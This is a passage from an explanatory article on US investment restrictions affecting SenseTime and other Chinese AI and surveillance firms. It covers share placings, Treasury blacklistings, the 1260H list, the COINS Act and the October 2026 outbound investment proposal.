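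Neither version of the export rules affects who may buy shares. To bring SenseTime's shares under the investment ban, Treasury would have to put SenseTime Group Inc. on the blacklist by name. Under the COINS Act, part of the annual defence law for 2026, the President must report every two years on whether any company on the Pentagon's separate 1260H list qualifies for the investment blacklist, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). Caixin Global's *Pentagon Blacklists Alibaba, Baidu and BYD Over Alleged Military Ties* (2026), which covered new additions to the 1260H list in February 2026, identified SenseTime's parent company rather than a subsidiary.

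## What happened afterwards to SenseTime and to US limits on investing in Chinese AI?

SenseTime's shares more than doubled within days of listing. John and Kwok reported in *SenseTime shares up 150% since late December IPO* that the shares reached HK$9.7 in early January 2022, 152% above the IPO price. The price fell sharply in mid-2022, when most early shareholders became free to sell.

SenseTime has since raised money through placings, in which banks find a group of investors to buy new shares at an agreed price. Slaughter and May (2024) advised the banks on a placing in June 2024. SenseTime's *Placing of New Class B Shares Under General Mandate* (2025) describes both December placings, and The Bamboo Works' *SenseTime raises $318 million in share placement at 6.25% discount* gives the terms of the July 2025 placing.

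| Placing | New shares (billion) | Price (HK$) | Raised before costs (HK$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 1.67 | about 1.20 | about 2.0 |
| December 2024 | 1.87 | 1.50 | 2.80 |
| July 2025 | 1.67 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| December 2025 | 1.75 | 1.80 | 3.15 |
| April 2026 | 1.70 | 1.91 | 3.25 |

Slaughter and May (2026) put the proceeds of SenseTime's April 2026 share sale at HK$3.23 billion (US$412 million), probably after costs. The shares sold at half the IPO price and 8.6% below the previous day's close, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. SenseTime planned to spend 40% of the money on computing infrastructure and 30% on generative AI, software that produces text, images and video.

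The five placings raised about HK$13.7 billion, more than twice as much as the IPO. But SenseTime had to issue 8.7 billion shares to raise it, compared with 1.5 billion in the IPO. As a result, an investor who has held the same number of shares since 2021 now owns about a fifth less of the company. At the April price, SenseTime was worth about HK$80 billion, down from HK$128 billion at the IPO.

American institutions could apparently buy shares in at least one SenseTime placing. SenseTime announced its December 2025 sale as an offer only outside the United States, but the completion notice, in Reuters' *SenseTime Completes Private Placement of New Class B Shares* (2025), also cited Rule 144A, a US exemption that lets large institutions buy unregistered shares. Between the two notices, Treasury had confirmed that a separate set of US investment rules allowed Americans to buy new shares of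 a class that already trades. That may explain the difference, or the second notice may just use standard wording. SenseTime's *Placing of New Class B Shares Under General Mandate* (2024) had also described the December 2024 placing as offshore only, so these announcements may be a poor guide to who could buy.

It is less clear whether Americans could buy shares in the April 2026 placing. Slaughter and May's summary does not mention where HSBC, which ran the placing, could sell the shares. The investment blacklist gave SenseTime no legal reason to exclude Americans.

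### A profit, and a new main business

SenseTime (2026) reported a net profit of RMB620 million on revenue of RMB2.91 billion for the first half of 2026, its first profit since listing. The profit depended partly on a rise in the estimated value of its stakes in other AI companies. SenseTime's adjusted figure, which is meant to better reflect the underlying business, was a loss of RMB390 million, down from a loss of about RMB1.19 billion a year earlier. Accounting effects thus made SenseTime look healthier than its operations were, after making it look much less healthy in 2020.

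Generative AI brought in nearly 80% of revenue, and computer vision about 17%, or RMB500 million. In the first half of 2021, the Smart City line alone had brought in almost half. These figures probably exaggerate how far the company moved away from surveillance.

SenseTime's *商汤科技再获中国视觉AI市场份额第一* (2026), a company post about its market share, gives one reason for doubt. It cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that SenseTime had 19.5% of a RMB4.32 billion Chinese market for computer vision in the same half-year. That is about RMB840 million, far more than the RMB500 million SenseTime reported for computer vision worldwide. IDC may define the market differently. But SenseTime is also adding language models to its city video software and may count some of that work as generative AI.

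In the post, SenseTime claims that it still leads in public safety and city management. Its SenseFoundry software can now link people, vehicles and events across a city, and staff can search stored footage by typing a description. The company's main example is flood control, though the same search would be just as useful for finding a person. Its 2021 prospectus similarly mentioned natural disasters but not the police.

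### The eight companies Treasury listed next

The US Treasury added eight more companies to the investment blacklist on 16 December 2021, while SenseTime was reworking its share sale. Its *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms* (2021) lists a separate accusation against each company.

| Company | What Treasury alleged |
|---|---|
| CloudWalk | Developed face recognition to track Tibetans and Uyghurs and warn the authorities of gatherings |
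| Dawning Information Industry | Supplied data systems to the military; a subsidiary built a computing centre used to monitor people in Xinjiang |
| Leon Technology | Helped build the IJOP, the Xinjiang police's data system |
| Megvii | Developed software that could recognise Uyghurs and alert the authorities |
| NetPosa | Owned or controlled a company that at one point tracked over 2.5 million people in Xinjiang |
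| DJI | Supplied drones to the Xinjiang police |
| Meiya Pico | Developed an app that monitors files and messages on phones |
| Yitu | Helped develop face recognition that looks only for Uyghurs |

Treasury published no evidence for these claims either, but several are more specific than its claims about SenseTime. For example, it linked Leon and DJI to the Xinjiang police, which it had not done with SenseTime.

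Treasury also chose the company names better this time. It listed Megvii Technology Limited, the group's parent, for owning or controlling an operating company in Beijing. Six days earlier, it had listed a SenseTime subsidiary on the same legal ground, but not the parent. Treasury clearly had no general policy against listing parent companies, so it is a little more likely that it left out SenseTime's parent by mistake.

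The ban therefore covered CloudWalk's and Megvii's own shares. CloudWalk still went public in Shanghai in May 2022, at about 29% below its earlier valuation. It had lost almost US$400 million in three years, and other Chinese technology companies were also accepting low prices because private capital was becoming scarce. Shanghai's investors are mostly Chinese, so the ban excluded few potential buyers.

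Megvii has still not gone public. It planned a Hong Kong share sale in 2019, before the investment blacklist existed, so the blacklist cannot explain why that plan failed. In 2022 Megvii laid off staff in several departments. GGV Capital, an American venture capital firm, later announced that it intended to give up its stake in Megvii, although the blacklist does not cover shares in private companies.

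### What the ban changed

The Uyghur Human Rights Project had asked the US government for further sanctions on SenseTime in September 2021. After the IPO, its advocacy director, Louisa Greve, told The Guardian that investment bans were "a huge leap in leverage". She was concerned that American pension funds, university endowments and ordinary savers could end up financing abuses.

Keeping American savings out of surveillance companies could be worthwhile even if it has little effect on them. Blacklisting SenseTime did badly by this standard because Americans could still buy its shares. That is an argument for naming the right company rather than against investment bans in general.

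Leverage is a harder test to meet, because the company has to lose something it cannot easily replace. The sceptics' case is strong for December 2021, when Chinese state money replaced the departing foreign funds. It is less clear who has supported SenseTime since then, because in its placing announcements the company promised at least six independent buyers but did not name them. Still, SenseTime has raised HK$13.7 billion in under two years, with a global bank running the latest sale, so it is hardly cut off from capital.

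There is no clear sign that the investment ban changed SenseTime's conduct. The company had left its Xinjiang policing venture more than two years earlier, and it still promotes its public safety business. The growth of generative AI gave it a strong commercial reason to change direction, regardless of sanctions. SenseTime has also adapted one of its models to more than ten Chinese chip platforms, but the Entity List and wider US limits on chip exports are much more likely to have caused this than the investment ban.

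SenseTime's share price cannot show how much the ban reduced demand for its shares, because the company's long record of losses, the end of the selling restrictions in 2022 and the billions of new shares all pushed the price down. Even the jump after FTSE Russell's announcement in January 2023 does not show how many buyers the ban had kept away.

Comparing the three face recognition companies does not help much either. The ban covered CloudWalk, which went public, and Megvii, which did not. SenseTime also went public, but the ban did not cover the shares it sold. All three had already faced Entity List restrictions, and each was losing money or cutting staff. A convincing estimate of the ban's effect would need many more companies, including similar ones that Treasury did not blacklist.

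### From naming companies to restricting types of investment

Treasury then largely stopped adding companies to the investment blacklist, which had not grown since 2021 according to NTD's *Pentagon Pressed to Add to China Blacklist*. Some members of Congress want to force additions. A bill drafted in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would blacklist companies within 90 days of the Pentagon naming them as Chinese military companies. A Senate bill from May 2026 would also require additions, and was in committee according to PolicySoup's *S. 4581 (119th)* (2026).

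The Pentagon's 1260H list, which limits Pentagon contracting but does not itself ban investment, has grown quickly. The Pentagon added CloudWalk in October 2022 and Megvii in January 2024. Liu (2026) reported in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* that a June 2026 update expanded the list from 134 entities to 188, adding Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Alibaba's shares fell 1.43% that day, while Baidu's and BYD's rose slightly. Investors did not react with heavy selling, though one day in a weak market is limited evidence.

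SenseTime's place on the 1260H list is less certain. Caixin Global's February 2026 coverage named the parent company, SenseTime Group Inc., but Liu did not mention SenseTime among the companies in the June update. That omission is weak evidence that the Pentagon removed it, because news reports concentrate on additions.

In August 2023, President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI, and Treasury's outbound investment rule took effect on 2 January 2025. Unlike the blacklist, this rule can apply to a company that Treasury has not named, so American investors have to work out for themselves whether the company does restricted work. If it does, the rule either bans the deal or requires them to report it. For AI, the outcome depends on what a system is for and how much computing power went into training it.

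The US Treasury received about 100 reports of chip and AI investments in the first 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That count is weak evidence of how much investment the rule stopped, because investors do not report deals they never make.

Congress wrote the programme into law on 18 December 2025 with the COINS Act. The law adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and extends the programme to countries including Russia and Iran. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified*, explained that the law will also require Americans to sell their holdings in companies on the older blacklist within a period that Treasury will set by regulation. Americans may keep these holdings until Treasury issues the regulations.

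Treasury proposed the new outbound regulations on 22 October 2026. They would ban covered American investments in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). Investors would no longer be able to go ahead with some AI deals by reporting them. According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), the proposal drops the computing thresholds because rapid AI progress had made it impractical to identify advanced models with a single number. The definition would also cover robots, driverless cars and drones that run on AI models.

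A 1260H listing would ban any deal that investors would otherwise only have to report. SenseTime's status on that list would matter little, because the proposal would already ban covered investments in it as an AI developer.

The public can comment on the proposed rules until 7 December 2026, and the law requires final regulations by 13 March 2027. The rules would not be retroactive, according to *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

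### Would the rules catch a sale like SenseTime's now?

The US outbound investment rules probably don't cover purchases of SenseTime's publicly traded shares. The current rule exempts publicly traded securities, and Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025) lists the same exemption in the new law. Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, reported that the October proposal would also exempt stock purchases and investments of US$50,000 or less.

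An IPO doesn't fit the exemption neatly, because investors commit their money before the shares trade. Treasury addressed this in guidance on 23 December 2025. According to Simpson Thacher's *New Treasury Guidance Clarifies Publicly Traded Securities Exception to Outbound Rule* (2026), the exemption covers IPO shares if they are publicly traded by the time the investor acquires them. Cornerstone investors can therefore sign up in advance, but they lose the exemption if they also get special rights, such as the right to appoint a director.

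American underwriters have less freedom under the current rule. Simpson Thacher and Freshfields both concluded that the rule can still apply if a bank acquires shares in an IPO before they trade. Egan and colleagues read the guidance more generously. The COINS Act should settle the question by exempting shares that a bank holds temporarily as an underwriter.

| US restriction | Buying listed shares | Buying in an IPO | Private funding round |
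|---|---|---|---|
| Investment blacklist | Banned if Treasury names the issuer | Banned if Treasury names the issuer | Not covered |
| Outbound rule in force | Allowed | Allowed if the shares trade when the buyer gets them | Banned, reportable or allowed, depending on the AI system |
| October 2026 proposal | Allowed | Probably allowed on the same terms | Banned for AI developers |

The outbound rules would have mattered much more to SenseTime before 2021. In 2018, Silver Lake and Qualcomm bought private shares in the company, the kind of deal the October proposal would ban.

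Treasury's reason for concentrating on private deals is that American investors often help a company succeed in ways besides providing money. Small shareholders on a stock exchange rarely do. This is a good reason to exempt trading between investors, where the company receives nothing, but a weaker one to exempt IPOs and placings, which raise money for the company. Under the proposal, an American fund could not join a Chinese AI start-up's early funding rounds but could buy shares in its IPO, unless Treasury had blacklisted that company.

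### China's objections

In July 2026 China's commerce ministry said that US threats of new sanctions on Chinese AI companies had no factual or legal basis and amounted to "AI hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). Responding to accusations that Chinese companies had trained their models on the outputs of American ones, the ministry argued that American companies do the same. It promised to take "all necessary measures" against any action that caused material harm to China's interests. Alibaba and Baidu have separately rejected the Pentagon's description of them as military companies.

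The complaint that Washington is trying to hold back Chinese technology has more force against the October 2026 proposal than against the 2021 blacklisting. In 2021 Treasury made a specific accusation against SenseTime, which the company's own patent application partly supported. The proposal would restrict investment in a Chinese company simply for developing AI, even if it had never sold anything to the police or the army.
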